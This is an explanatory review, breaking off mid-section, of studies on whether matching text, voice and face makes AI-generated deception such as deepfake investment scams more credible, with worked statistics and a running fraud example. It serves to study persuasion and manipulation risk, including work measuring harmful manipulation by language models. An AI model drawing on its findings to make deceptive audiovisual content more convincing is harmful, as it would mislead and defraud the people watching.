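# Whether agreement between text, voice and face makes AI-generated deception more persuasive

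## What it means for text, voice and face to agree

Cross-modal agreement is the degree to which a message's wording, the speaker's voice, and the speaker's face and body match in meaning, emotion, identity and timing. Psychologists have long studied it in human speakers, mostly as a possible sign of honesty and as a factor in first impressions. It now matters for artificial speakers too, because generative AI can write a message, speak it and animate a face to match. Some of the results are deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered audio or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Others are embodied agents, which are conversational AIs with a visible character that usually also speaks. It remains an open question whether a false or manipulative message is more convincing when its text, voice and face agree than when the same channels don't.

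Suppose a fraudster wants people to buy shares in a worthless company, and tells them that a takeover on Friday will double the price. The fraudster could send this claim as a text message, have a warm, unhurried synthetic voice read the same sentences aloud, or make a video of an adviser at a desk who uses confident words, speaks in a confident tone, and smiles when a pleased person would. The claim is equally false in each version, and the video offers no better evidence for it than the text. If more people believe the video, the agreement between words, voice and face is only one of several differences that could explain why.

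### Channels, cues and kinds of agreement

A modality, or channel, is a form in which a message reaches someone: written text, voice, or a visible face and body. Text counts as a separate channel even though people read with their eyes. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of 53 studies of trust in artificial agents, likewise lists visual, auditory, tactile and textual modalities. A cue is a feature of the message or speaker that people use to judge credibility, such as pitch, expression or choice of words, and one channel carries many cues at once. Speech also contains words, so researchers who want to study the words alone have to remove everything else.

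Channels can agree in meaning, emotion or identity. *How verbal-nonverbal consistency shapes the truth* (ten Brinke and Weisbuch, 2020) describes an experiment on meaning, in which people responded more slowly and made more errors when a speaker said "chop" while making a twisting gesture. Channels agree in emotion when, for example, a cheerful sentence comes in a cheerful voice. They can agree in identity because faces and voices both convey who a person is, along with gender, age and emotional state, as *A unified coding strategy for processing faces and voices* explains. Anyone would notice a child's voice coming from an elderly man, but finer mismatches of identity are easy to miss. People match strangers' faces to strangers' voices with low accuracy, and in some of the studies covered in *Unimodal and cross-modal identity judgements using an audio-visual sorting task* they did no better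 than chance. A slightly mismatched voice is therefore harder to notice in an invented financial adviser than in a fake of the viewer's own brother.

Agreement in timing means that sound and movement coincide, and without it other kinds of agreement may have no effect. Chen and Spence (2017), in *Assessing the Role of the ‘Unity Assumption’ on Multisensory Integration*, review what leads observers to assume that a sight and a sound come from one source. In one experiment they discuss, telling participants that a face and a voice belonged together made them hear the voice as coming from nearer the face, but not when one lagged the other by 150 milliseconds. Chen and Spence also favour treating the assumption of a common source as a matter of degree, an approach that also suits agreement in general.

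A mismatch is a noticeable conflict between channels. It can be deliberate, as when people use irony or soften a criticism with a friendly manner. In *When Words and Bodies Disagree*, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026) animated a virtual woman who says "I am happy for you" while her body conveys something else. Their definition of a mismatch is broader than conflict and covers any case in which the body carries information that the words lack. It includes a manager who delivers bad news with a kind expression, though an employee may see no conflict between the two.

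Agreement is awkward to measure. ten Brinke and Weisbuch asked viewers directly whether a speaker's visible behaviour was inconsistent with the words, but viewers may call a person inconsistent because they already dislike or distrust that person. Weisbuch, Ambady and colleagues (2010), in *On Being Consistent*, avoided this problem by having one group rate transcripts and another rate silent video, then taking the absolute difference between the two ratings. A small difference meant high consistency, whether the ratings themselves were high or low. This method measures consistency only on the dimension that the raters scored, such as happiness, and does not detect mismatches in timing or identity.

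### Adding a channel, improving it, making it fit

Comparisons of media often fail to separate three changes. The first is adding a channel, such as turning a fraudster's text into speech or the speech into video. Any resulting change in belief is a channel effect. The second is making a channel more realistic, such as replacing a robotic voice with one that passes for human. The third is making the channels agree, which changes how well they fit together but not their number or quality. The agreement effect is the resulting change in belief or trust beyond what each channel contributes by itself.

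Making one channel more realistic can reduce its agreement with the others, as when a fraudster improves only the voice. Gong and Nass (2007), in *When a Talking-Face Computer Agent is Half-Human and Half-Humanoid*, observed that engineers tended to choose the best available technology for each channel separately, which could pair a recorded human voice with a plainly artificial face. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* supports the idea that uneven realism, such as artificial eyes in a humanlike face, can make a character eerie.

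Altering agreement alone is hard because a change of tone or expression also changes what that channel conveys. To avoid this, ten Brinke and Weisbuch delayed the soundtrack of their videos by 600 milliseconds, which changed the fit between channels but left every word, tone and expression as it was. Viewers may take a lag that long for a technical fault, so it is a cleaner manipulation of timing than of agreement in general. *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate*, which concerns lie detection, makes two kinds of comparison, neither of which isolates agreement. One study compares text with video, which adds channels, and others vary whether speakers hold or avert their gaze, which alters a cue within a channel.

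### Three hypotheses about agreement

People may have a consistency preference, meaning that they trust channels more when they agree, whatever those channels convey. Weisbuch and colleagues proposed a version of this for liking, in which people whose words and manner matched would make a better impression, even if both were gloomy, because inconsistency would confuse observers and suggest deceit. Processing fluency, which is how easy a message feels to take in, could explain this preference. People can mistake that ease for a sign that the message is true, so channels that are easy to combine could lend credibility to worthless content. However, not every kind of difficulty reliably makes a message less credible. In an experiment described in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, background noise had no effect on how true listeners thought spoken statements were.

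Under the adding-up hypothesis, a warm voice and a warm face each make a message more persuasive, and both together persuade more than the better one alone, but the match between them has no additional effect. Mileva, Tompkinson and colleagues (2018) describe first impressions this way in *Audiovisual Integration in Social Evaluation*, with face and voice contributing independently. The viewer may be treating the two as separate evidence, which would be a mistake if one AI system had generated both.

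The remaining hypothesis is a mismatch penalty. Ordinary speakers are mostly coherent, so coherence may not increase trust, while a conflict may reduce it. Gong and Nass cite an earlier experiment in which people judged a synthetic voice more harshly when it was paired with a human face than when it had no face.

If there is only a mismatch penalty, improving the fit between a deepfake's text, voice and face stops making it more persuasive once viewers no longer notice conflicts. If there is a consistency preference, better fit could keep adding to its persuasiveness beyond that point. If cues merely add up, a more likeable voice would make the deepfake more persuasive, but better fit would not.

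Comparing text with video cannot show which of these hypotheses is right. Cross-modal agreement is undefined for text alone, because there is no second channel for it to agree with. Moving to video adds a voice and a face, with all their cues, and introduces some level of agreement at the same time. It also changes how people take in the message. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* points out that readers can go back over a text, while listeners usually hear speech once. If video is more persuasive, the result is consistent with all three hypotheses. If video and text are equally persuasive, a likeable face may have offset poor agreement between the channels.

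### The two-by-two design

A better test varies the face and the voice independently. In the investment example, the experimenter would prepare warm and cold versions of the adviser's face and voice, and show viewers all four pairings. Every pairing uses the same wording and includes both channels, so neither the wording nor the number of channels can explain a difference in ratings. The experimenter then calculates the interaction, which is the gain from a warm face when the voice is warm, minus the gain from a warm face when the voice is cold. If the face adds the same amount either way, the interaction is zero. The invented trust ratings below, on a nine-point scale, show what we would expect under each hypothesis, assuming warm cues also help on their own.

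| Pairing | Cues only add up | Adding up, plus a bonus for matching | Adding up, minus a penalty for mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm face, warm voice | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Warm face, cold voice | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Cold face, warm voice | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Cold face, cold voice | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Interaction | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The warm pair ranks highest in every column, so its success is not evidence of an agreement effect. The cold pair is the informative row because a real preference for consistency should help an adviser who looks and sounds cold. Experimenters who leave out that pair cannot calculate the interaction.

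The last two columns differ by exactly one point in every row, so an experimenter can't distinguish a bonus for matching from a penalty for mismatch using the four pairings alone. The experimenter also needs reference points from outside those pairings. Suppose the midpoint, 5, is neutral, and the warm voice alone and the warm face alone each score 6. Simple addition then predicts 7 for the warm pair and 5 for a mixed pair. An 8 for the warm pair would suggest a bonus, while a 4 for a mixed pair would suggest a penalty. This assumes that the mere presence of a second channel doesn't affect the score. The natural way to check is to pair the voice with a neutral face, which neither matches nor contradicts it.

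*ERP Evidence for Cross-Modal Effects on Attractiveness Perception* shows why a voice-alone baseline is useful, though it covers attractiveness, not honesty. Participants judged voices alone, with matching faces and with mismatching faces. Compared with the voice alone, matching faces sped up their judgments without changing them, while mismatching faces changed them. This looks more like a penalty for mismatch than a benefit from agreement, although an unattractive face would also make an attractive voice seem less attractive if people simply added the cues together.

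Experiments that tested all four combinations of two kinds of face and two kinds of voice have produced conflicting results on whether the effect of the face depends on the voice. Vives, Frances and Baus (2023), in *Automating weighing of faces and voices based on cue saliency*, combined trustworthy and untrustworthy faces and voices and found no such interaction. Gong and Nass combined human and synthetic faces and voices and found that people trusted matched pairs more.

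### Credibility, persuasion and manipulation

Most of this research measures credibility judgments, which are ratings of whether a speaker or message is honest, trustworthy or authentic. Persuasion, by contrast, is a change in belief, attitude or behaviour. A viewer may think a financial adviser is honest and still not invest, or distrust him and invest a little anyway. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion directly. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI model, then made choices that included whether to commit money.

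Discernment is the ability to tell true from false, or real from fabricated, and it can stay the same while belief changes. In ten Brinke and Weisbuch's videos, people claimed, truthfully or falsely, to like someone. Viewers believed 65% of the true claims and 56% of the false ones, a gap of nine percentage points. If better agreement raised both figures by five points, viewers would believe more lies but be no worse at telling lies from truths. A study that used only false messages would show the increase in belief but not whether discernment had changed.

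None of these measures can establish that an influence was improper. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses persuasion as the umbrella term and divides it by method. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is the special case that creates a false belief. Manipulation doesn't require deception, since someone who plays on a client's guilt to close a sale may say nothing untrue. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because a fitness coach may cite good evidence and shame the client in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report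 2026* (2026) also describes the distinction as contentious among researchers.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation causes the first by undermining a person's reasoning, even when it fails. Harm in the outcome depends on whether the person changes course and suffers for it. The researchers call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because honest arguments can produce the same changes.

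The fraudster's tip is deceptive in all three versions, and agreement could change only how well the deception works. Whether a true tip can be manipulative is less settled. A fitting voice and face add no reason to believe it, but presenting honest advice pleasantly is hardly manipulation unless it is likely to impair the listener's judgment. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments as text chats, and King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, listed audio and video among the topics Google DeepMind would investigate next.

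## How people combine a face and a voice into one impression

Perception researchers have a mathematical account of how people merge what they see with what they hear. They developed it for physical properties such as size and location, but it also implies that a face and a voice should contribute independently to an impression of trustworthiness, as long as viewers attribute them to the same speaker. Most experiments on trustworthiness fit that prediction, and the exceptions help to show how large an effect of agreement could still be.

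### Weighting each channel by its reliability

The account treats each channel as an instrument that gives a reading with some error. Write σ for the typical size of a channel's error (its standard deviation), so that σ² is the variance. The most precise way to combine the readings is a weighted average in which channel i has the weight

w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ(1/σ_j²),

where the sum runs over all the channels. The weights add up to 1, and a channel with smaller errors has a larger weight. The combined estimate has a variance of 1/Σ(1/σ_j²), which is lower than the variance of any channel alone.

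Suppose someone rates the fraudster's video adviser on a nine-point trust scale, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1 when judging the face and 2 when judging the voice. Each channel is weighted by the reciprocal of its variance, which is 1 for the face and 0.25 for the voice. Dividing by their sum gives the face a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the voice a weight of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If the rating would be 7 from the face alone and 5 from the voice alone, the combined rating is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6. The combined variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, compared with 1 for the face alone and 4 for the voice alone. These figures hold only if the two channels' errors are independent, which may not be so when one AI system generates both.

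With fixed weights the interaction is zero, because raising the voice from 5 to 7 adds 0.4 points whatever the face suggests. Averaging still differs from the adding-up hypothesis, since a face and a voice that each suggest a 7 average exactly 7. Under averaging, the pair can get a higher rating than the better channel alone only if viewers also start from an expectation, such as that a stranger deserves a 5. If that expectation has the same weight as the voice, a 7 from the voice alone gives a rating of 6, a 7 from the face alone gives 6.6, and both together give about 6.7. The interaction is zero here too, so experimenters need ratings of each channel alone to tell averaging from adding.

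Trust, unlike size and location, has no physical true value. An experimenter who hides a loudspeaker can measure the error in each listener's guess about its location, but no instrument can establish that a face deserves a 6 for trustworthiness. Whether the adviser is lying is a matter of fact, but a rating of his face does not measure that fact. For trust, σ can only describe how much people's judgments of the same face or voice vary. A lower combined variance therefore means more consistent judgments, which may be no more accurate.

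People can agree about who seems trustworthy and still be wrong. In *Social Perception of Faces*, Rezlescu (2013) had people rate photographs of speakers and recordings of them producing a single vowel. Raters largely agreed about which voices sounded trustworthy, much as they did about faces. But the trust ratings of the speakers' voices and faces were not significantly correlated among either the men or the women, as they should have been if both revealed an honest character. The analysis covered only 17 men and 9 women, so a weaker link could exist. With 17 men, a correlation would have had to reach about 0.48 to be significant.

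### One source or two

Averaging two cues makes sense only if they come from the same source. *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* gives the example of a pedestrian who hears a loud motor while looking at a car across the street. Combining sight and sound helps the pedestrian locate the car if the noise comes from it, but is dangerous if the noise comes from another car that the pedestrian has not yet seen. People therefore need to infer whether the cues share a source before combining them.

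In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) modeled how people judge whether a sight and a sound share a source, and tested the model on 19 people. Participants saw a flash, heard a tone, or got both at once, each in one of five horizontal positions, and reported where the flash and the tone had been. The researchers estimated the typical error at 2.14 degrees for vision and 9.2 degrees for hearing. If participants had been certain of a common source, weighting each sense by its precision would have given vision about 95% of the weight. They were far from certain, and the flash pulled the perceived position of the tone less as the distance between them grew.

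The arithmetic of error explains why distance matters. With errors of that size, readings of a single event typically differ by about 9.4 degrees. A gap of 5 degrees is therefore unremarkable, while a gap of 30 degrees would be a rare accident if there were only one source. In the model, an observer weighs both possibilities:

estimate = P(one source) × merged estimate + P(two sources) × separate estimate.

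This model accounted for 97% of the variance in the responses, while one that always merged the two signals accounted for 56%. People also shift gradually from merging the signals to separating them. They often combine cues partially when the mismatch is moderate, according to *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a review of this research.

A large enough mismatch between a face and a voice should therefore stop people from combining them, without necessarily lowering trust. Suppose a viewer decides that the adviser's voice belongs to someone else and rates him on his face alone. If his face is trustworthy and the voice isn't, his rating rises because the voice no longer lowers it. In the reverse case his rating falls by the same amount, so the average for mismatched pairs doesn't change. A mismatch penalty requires the viewer to draw a further conclusion, such as that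 someone has tampered with the video.

A trustworthy face with an untrustworthy voice is weak evidence that the two come from different sources. If the two impressions are as weakly related as Rezlescu's ratings suggest, many real people have one without the other. But no real person has a human face and a synthetic voice. This may be why Gong and Nass found that people trusted matched pairs more when the mismatched pairs combined human and synthetic faces and voices, while studies that combine trustworthy and untrustworthy ones mostly find no such preference.

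### Half a second of face and voice

Vives and colleagues tested whether people can avoid combining a face and a voice, and which of the two affects their impression more. They recorded 130 men saying "hola", had 53 people rate the greetings for trustworthiness, and kept 24 that were at least one standard deviation above or below the average. They then paired these voices with 24 male faces whose trustworthiness was either equal or opposite to the voice's. For example, the inconsistent face for a voice 1.25 standard deviations below average was 1.25 above. The faces were computer-generated in the first three experiments and photographs of real men in the last.

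On each trial, participants saw a still face for 500 milliseconds while the greeting played, and gave a rating from 1 to 9. One group rated only the voice (Experiment 1a), another rated only the face (Experiment 1b), and the other two rated the person as a whole (Experiments 2 and 3). The results below are regression coefficients, with standard errors in parentheses. Because the researchers coded untrustworthy stimuli as −1 and trustworthy ones as 1, their ratings differ by twice the coefficient.

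| Experiment | Participants | Faces | Rated | Effect of voice | Effect of face | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 26 | Artificial | Voice | 0.47 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.04) | −0.01 (0.04) |
| 1b | 25 | Artificial | Face | 0.34 (0.10) | 0.25 (0.07) | −0.02 (0.04) |
| 2 | 39 | Artificial | Person | 0.45 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.04) |
| 3 | 42 | Real | Person | 0.24 (0.05) | 0.44 (0.08) | 0.02 (0.03) |

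Participants could not fully ignore either channel. Those who rated only voices still gave higher ratings when the face looked trustworthy. Among those who rated only faces, the estimated effect of the voice was larger than that of the face, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

Mileva and colleagues found the same thing for dominance, in an experiment where 80 students tried to judge people by one channel and disregard the other. The channel they attended to had a much larger effect on their ratings, but the one they tried to ignore still had some influence. This suggests that advice to disregard a caller's pleasant voice would weaken its influence without removing it.

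The weights also changed with the stimuli. With artificial faces, the voice had more than three times the effect of the face (0.45 against 0.13). With real faces and the same kind of greeting, the face had nearly twice the effect of the voice (0.44 against 0.24). Vives and colleagues attribute this to distinctiveness, meaning how much the items in a set differ from one another. Nine new raters judged the real faces to be less alike than the voices (average similarity of 3.13 against 4.53 out of 9). Within Experiment 3, voices also had less effect when paired with a more distinctive face.

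This loosely fits reliability weighting. When faces look alike, it is harder to judge how trustworthy each one is, and the formula would give such noisy judgments a low weight. But the researchers measured how similar the items were, not how much judgments of each item varied, so they did not test the formula itself. They also suggest that people may instead discount artificial faces because they don't belong to real people. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, since the real faces were both more natural and more varied. If naturalness is what counts, a more realistic deepfake face would carry more weight in the overall impression, whether it improved that impression or worsened it, but if distinctiveness is what counts, realism alone would not increase the face's weight.

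### How large an agreement effect could remain

None of the four experiments found an interaction between face and voice, but this rules out an agreement effect only if they measured the interaction precisely enough. In Experiment 3, the average rating was 5.44, and adding the coefficients to that average or subtracting them from it gives the approximate mean rating for each pairing of face and voice.

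| Pairing | Calculation | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy face, trustworthy voice | 5.44 + 0.44 + 0.24 + 0.02 | 6.14 |
| Trustworthy face, untrustworthy voice | 5.44 + 0.44 − 0.24 − 0.02 | 5.62 |
| Untrustworthy face, trustworthy voice | 5.44 − 0.44 + 0.24 − 0.02 | 5.22 |
| Untrustworthy face, untrustworthy voice | 5.44 − 0.44 − 0.24 + 0.02 | 4.78 |

The two pairings in which face and voice matched averaged 5.46 on a nine-point scale, and the two in which they didn't averaged 5.42. Agreement therefore raised ratings by only about 0.04 points, while a trustworthy face raised them by 0.88 and a trustworthy voice by 0.48. The man who both looked and sounded untrustworthy was rated lowest by a clear margin, even though his face and voice matched.

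The 0.04 is twice the interaction coefficient, so its standard error is also doubled, from 0.03 to 0.06. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.16. An agreement effect of one point, like those in the invented ratings of the two-by-two design, is far outside that range. But the range includes an effect of 0.15 points, which would be nearly a third as large as the effect of the voice. The planned sample sizes reflect this limit, because Vives and colleagues had calculated them to detect a relatively large effect.

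Pooling the four experiments, each weighted by the reciprocal of its squared standard error, gives an agreement effect of almost exactly zero and narrows the interval to roughly −0.07 to 0.07 points. That interval is somewhat too narrow, because the experiments used the same recordings and participants in two of them were told to ignore a channel.

Vives and colleagues used only clearly trustworthy or untrustworthy stimuli and paired each voice with a face of matching strength, so the cues either reinforced each other or cancelled out. They warn that this restricted range could have hidden an interaction that would appear with a wider range of faces and voices. A larger sample would not fix this limitation. All the speakers were also white or Latino men, and all the participants were Spanish.

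Comparing Experiments 2 and 3 also gives some evidence on whether agreement affects trust, although the researchers did not design them for this purpose. Experiment 2 paired real voices with artificial faces, a mismatch in realism, while Experiment 3 used real voices and real faces. Overall trust was almost the same, at 5.41 in Experiment 2 and 5.44 in Experiment 3. But the two experiments used different participants and different faces, so a difference of 0.3 points could easily have gone undetected.

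### Other experiments on trust

The main evidence that people don't simply add the effects of face and voice comes from Rezlescu's thesis. Forty-one people rated the trustworthiness of 12 men from a photograph and a vowel lasting about a second. The experiment paired trustworthy and untrustworthy faces and voices in all four combinations. Face and voice had effects of similar size and interacted significantly (p = 0.003). Rezlescu describes the interaction as super-additive, meaning that a trustworthy face and voice together raised ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects. The journal version, *Dominant Voices and Attractive Faces* (Rezlescu, Penton and colleagues, 2015), also reports equal contributions and a significant interaction for trust, but no interaction for attractiveness.

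The interaction was nontrivial, with a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size from 0 to 1) of 0.20, compared with 0.39 for the face and 0.44 for the voice. But each participant saw only three pairs of each kind, and the analysis averaged over those pairs, so it can't show whether the result would hold for other faces and voices. Vives and colleagues, by contrast, used a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual faces and voices. A neutral vowel is also less like a deceptive message than even a greeting is. If super-additivity occurs mainly when the voice contains no words, it would matter little for fraud.

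Mileva and colleagues used a whole sentence, "I wouldn't do that if I were you", which can sound like friendly advice or a threat. Forty students heard it paired with still photographs of faces and rated the speakers' trustworthiness. The average rating was 4.8 when the face and voice were both untrustworthy, 5.4 when only the voice was trustworthy, 6.0 when only the face was, and 6.2 when both were. Consistent pairs averaged 5.5 and mixed pairs 5.7, the opposite of what a preference for consistency would produce. The interaction was not significant, but it was close to significance in the negative direction, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a benefit from agreement of 0.05 points or more.

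In that experiment, faces also influenced trustworthiness ratings more than voices did, as in an earlier study by Tsankova and colleagues that Mileva's team cites. Much of the gap comes from the choice of stimuli. When people rated the photographs alone, the trustworthy and untrustworthy sets differed by 1.71 points, while the two sets of voices differed by only 0.87. When faces and voices were paired, the face moved ratings by 1.0 points and the voice by 0.4. Per point of difference in the stimuli, that is 0.58 for the face and 0.46 for the voice, which is much closer to equal. For dominance, the voices had the larger effect even though the faces differed more, so the weighting seems to depend partly on the trait.

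The same figures offer rough evidence that people average their impressions of a face and a voice rather than add them. The trustworthy photographs scored 6.29 alone, the trustworthy voices 5.48, and the two together 6.2. Adding the voice didn't raise trust above the level of the face alone, which is what averaging predicts. The comparison is imperfect because different people supplied the single-channel ratings, and because the researchers chose the highest-rated photograph of each person, which probably inflated the 6.29. Still, if people average, a fraudster whose adviser already looks very honest would gain little from adding a voice that sounds only fairly honest.

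Tyulina, Emmanouil and Levitan (2024), in *Understanding Linguistic and Visual Factors that Affect Human Trust Perception*, came closer to real conversation. They took clips of up to eight seconds from recorded dialogues, some truthful and some deceptive, and paired them with photographs for 150 online participants to rate. A trustworthy face raised standardised ratings by 0.26 standard deviations, and a trustworthy voice raised them by 0.14. The interaction between face and voice was significant (p = 0.04) but tiny. Averaged over male and female speakers, consistent pairs scored about 0.04 standard deviations above mixed ones, a seventh of the effect of the face. A trustworthy face with an untrustworthy voice also scored higher than the reverse, which Tyulina and colleagues interpreted as an interaction. However, that difference shows only that the face affected ratings more than the voice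 did, and it would appear even if the two effects simply added up.

In *Beyond Face Value (2025)*, 150 participants rated faces and voices in four conditions that varied whether the two matched in trustworthiness, and voices influenced the ratings more. The researchers also trained an AI model to predict the ratings, using separate neural networks for speech and image and combining their outputs at the end. Auditory features also dominated the model's predictions, although people and the model weighted some features differently. The stronger influence of voices does not show whether agreement helps, because one channel can matter more whether or not matching has an added effect. Together with the reversal between Vives's second and third experiments, however, it makes it unlikely that either faces or voices always matter more for trust.

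Simple addition of the separate effects of face and voice (or averaging, which looks the same in these designs) remains the best description of the evidence on agreement. Vives and colleagues found an effect of agreement near zero, Mileva and colleagues a slightly negative one, and Tyulina and colleagues a very small positive one. Rezlescu's result with vowels is the outlier and needs a replication with more speakers. A trustworthy face paired with a trustworthy voice still had the highest rating in each study that reported all four means, as either adding or averaging would predict.

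### From a greeting to a sales pitch

A greeting such as "hola" makes no claim that a listener could believe or disbelieve, so experiments with greetings can measure credibility but not persuasion or discernment. A greeting also has almost no meaning for a face to match or contradict, whereas a fake adviser in a scam has to look pleased at the promised profit and concerned about the approaching deadline. The faces in these experiments were still images, so the experiments couldn't test moving lips, changing expressions or timing. They varied whether the face and voice gave matching first impressions of character, and the lack of an effect there is little evidence about agreement in meaning, emotion or timing.

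Words can also change how trustworthy a speaker seems. In *The multimodal trust effects of face, voice, and sentence content*, 26 women looked at a face while judging voices speaking either a neutral or a romantic sentence, and the choice of sentence was an important predictor of trust. In Tyulina's clips, speakers who used more filler words or took longer to start talking received lower ratings. A single recorded word is too short to contain this kind of hesitation, and synthetic speech of any length can be generated without it.

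It is unclear whether agreement matters more or less in a longer message. Each new sentence gives viewers another chance to notice that the voice does not belong to the face, so small mismatches that go unnoticed in half a second could add up over five minutes. But viewers of a long message can also judge its content, and their first impression may fade.

An investment game in Rezlescu's thesis suggests that first impressions can survive some competing evidence. Players saw a partner's face and a summary of how that partner had treated earlier investors, and they still invested more with partners who had trustworthy faces, though the effect was small. In another study that Rezlescu discusses, players learned about their partners through repeated dealings. A trustworthy face had no significant effect overall, but among partners who had behaved well, those with trustworthy faces received more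 money. A fraudster who pays small early returns would fall into that group.

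## Consistent speech and behaviour are easier to follow and more readily believed

People seem to form a first impression by adding or averaging what a face and a voice suggest, with little regard for whether the two match. But viewers of a longer message also have to understand it, and agreement between channels could make that easier. According to the fluency account, this ease also makes the message more believable.

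### From ease to belief

ten Brinke and Weisbuch propose a chain of three steps. Listeners combine what they hear with what they see, which takes less effort when both convey the same thing. They experience the lower effort as a feeling of ease, usually without knowing where it comes from. They then attribute the ease to whatever they happen to be judging. Someone deciding whether a speaker is honest will take it as a sign of honesty, while someone deciding whether the speaker looks familiar could take the same feeling as a sign of familiarity.

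Good evidence shows that seeing a speaker helps people understand speech. In research that ten Brinke and Weisbuch review, listeners copied line drawings more accurately when the person describing them could gesture, and they used head and eyebrow movements to work out which word a speaker was stressing. An adviser who raises his eyebrows as he says "double" makes the promise a little easier to understand. Conflict between sight and sound makes speech harder to understand. When the lips form one syllable and the soundtrack contains another, people may hear a third.

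The evidence that people more readily believe what is easy to process came mostly from written statements and still images. Ten Brinke and Weisbuch wanted to know whether this also applied to people talking.

### Seventy-eight descriptions of a friend

Their first study used videos of about 40 seconds from a database built for lie-detection research. Forty speakers each appeared twice, once describing someone they liked and once pretending to like someone they disliked. Two videos were excluded because they contained the wrong kind of statement, leaving 78.

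Fourteen students rated how inconsistent each speaker's visible behaviour was with their words. Another 17 watched the videos and rated how easy the description was to understand, and 30 more did the same from transcripts. The researchers measured belief as the share of viewers who had judged each speaker truthful when the database was compiled. Because different people supplied each measure, one viewer's liking for a speaker could not have raised all of them.

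| Measures compared across the 78 videos | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Consistency and belief | 0.34 |
| Consistency and ease of following the video | 0.29 |
| Consistency and ease of following the transcript | −0.03 |
| Ease of following the video and belief | 0.45 |
| Ease of following the transcript and belief | 0.20 |

The third row shows that consistent speakers had an advantage only when people could see and hear them, which rules out the explanation that they simply chose clearer words.

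Each additional point of consistency on the seven-point scale was associated with an increase in belief of about five percentage points. When ten Brinke and Weisbuch held ease constant, the increase fell to about 3.4 points, so ease accounts for roughly a third of the link in their statistical model.

True descriptions in these videos averaged 4.31 for consistency and false ones 4.10, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of about 0.65 standard deviations (d = 0.65), so liars may still have been slightly less consistent. If consistency increases belief but reveals little about honesty, it will help liars about as much as it helps honest people.

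The correlations are hard to interpret because all the speakers claimed to like someone. Only a warm manner fits such a claim, so the students who rated consistency may largely have been rating warmth. The study included no cold but consistent case, such as a speaker describing a disliked person coldly. The database contained descriptions of disliked people, but ten Brinke and Weisbuch selected only the claims of liking.

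*Consistency between verbal and non-verbal affective cues* reports an experiment in which seven- and eight-year-olds could ask for information from a speaker they had already observed or from a new one. They favoured the observed speaker more strongly when that person's words and emotions had matched, as when a negative statement came with negative emotion. This supports a preference for consistency and not just warmth, at least in children choosing whom to ask. It doesn't show that the consistent speakers were easier to understand.

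The role of ease is also uncertain because nobody manipulated it. Viewers may find a speaker easier to follow because they already believe him, and a confident delivery could raise ratings of consistency, ease and honesty together. A mediation model can't separate these possibilities, and ten Brinke and Weisbuch acknowledge that it doesn't rule out other explanations.

### Delaying the sound

ten Brinke and Weisbuch's second study was the experiment with the 600-millisecond audio delay. They chose 24 of the videos, half of them truthful, that between 35% and 65% of earlier viewers had believed. They then made a delayed copy of each. Every participant saw 12 normal videos and 12 delayed ones, and rated each speaker from 1 ("definitely lying") to 6 ("definitely telling the truth"). Of the 107 people they recruited online, 95 passed the attention checks.

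The average rating was 3.79 for the normal videos and 3.63 for the delayed ones (d = 0.25). The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.27 points for the difference. The delay therefore probably reduced belief, but only by about 3% of the scale's length. These averages combine truthful and deceptive speakers, so they don't show whether the delay made viewers better at telling the two apart.

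This experiment is better evidence of cause than the correlations, but only for the claim that mismatched sound and lips reduce credibility. Sound and lips already match in an ordinary video, and the experiment did not test a closer match than that. Fixing a noticeable lag in a deepfake should therefore restore some lost credibility, but the result does not suggest that the deepfake would become more credible than a recording of a real person.

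The experiment also did little to test whether the delay made speech less believable by making it harder to follow. The 95 participants never rated how easy the videos were to follow. Later, ten Brinke and Weisbuch asked 20 other people to do so and analysed the answers of 18, who gave the normal videos an average of 5.00 out of 7 and the delayed ones 4.59. So the delay made speech harder to follow for one small group and less believable for another. The fluency account predicts both effects, but the delay might have reduced belief in some other way.

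The delayed videos may simply have felt wrong. Melanie Brucks, Jacqueline Rifkin and Jeff Johnson ran ten studies, described by Columbia Business School, on glitches in video calls. In several experiments they inserted glitches of less than a second into natural pauses in speech, so that viewers missed no information. Viewers still trusted telehealth providers less and were less willing to work with financial advisers. The best predictor of the harm was how unnatural a glitch felt, and glitches did no harm when viewers were looking at a shared screen instead of a person. An audio delay could also reduce trust without making the words harder to understand, although a frozen picture is not the same as a conflict between channels.

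### One-second delays and synthetic faces

No one seems to have directly replicated the 600-millisecond experiment. The nearest test is in *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), which reports three preregistered online experiments with an educational video about viruses. Viewers rated how easy the video was to watch on a slider from 0 to 100, and how accurate, authentic and believable it was on scales from 1 to 7. The average of the last three ratings was the measure of credibility.

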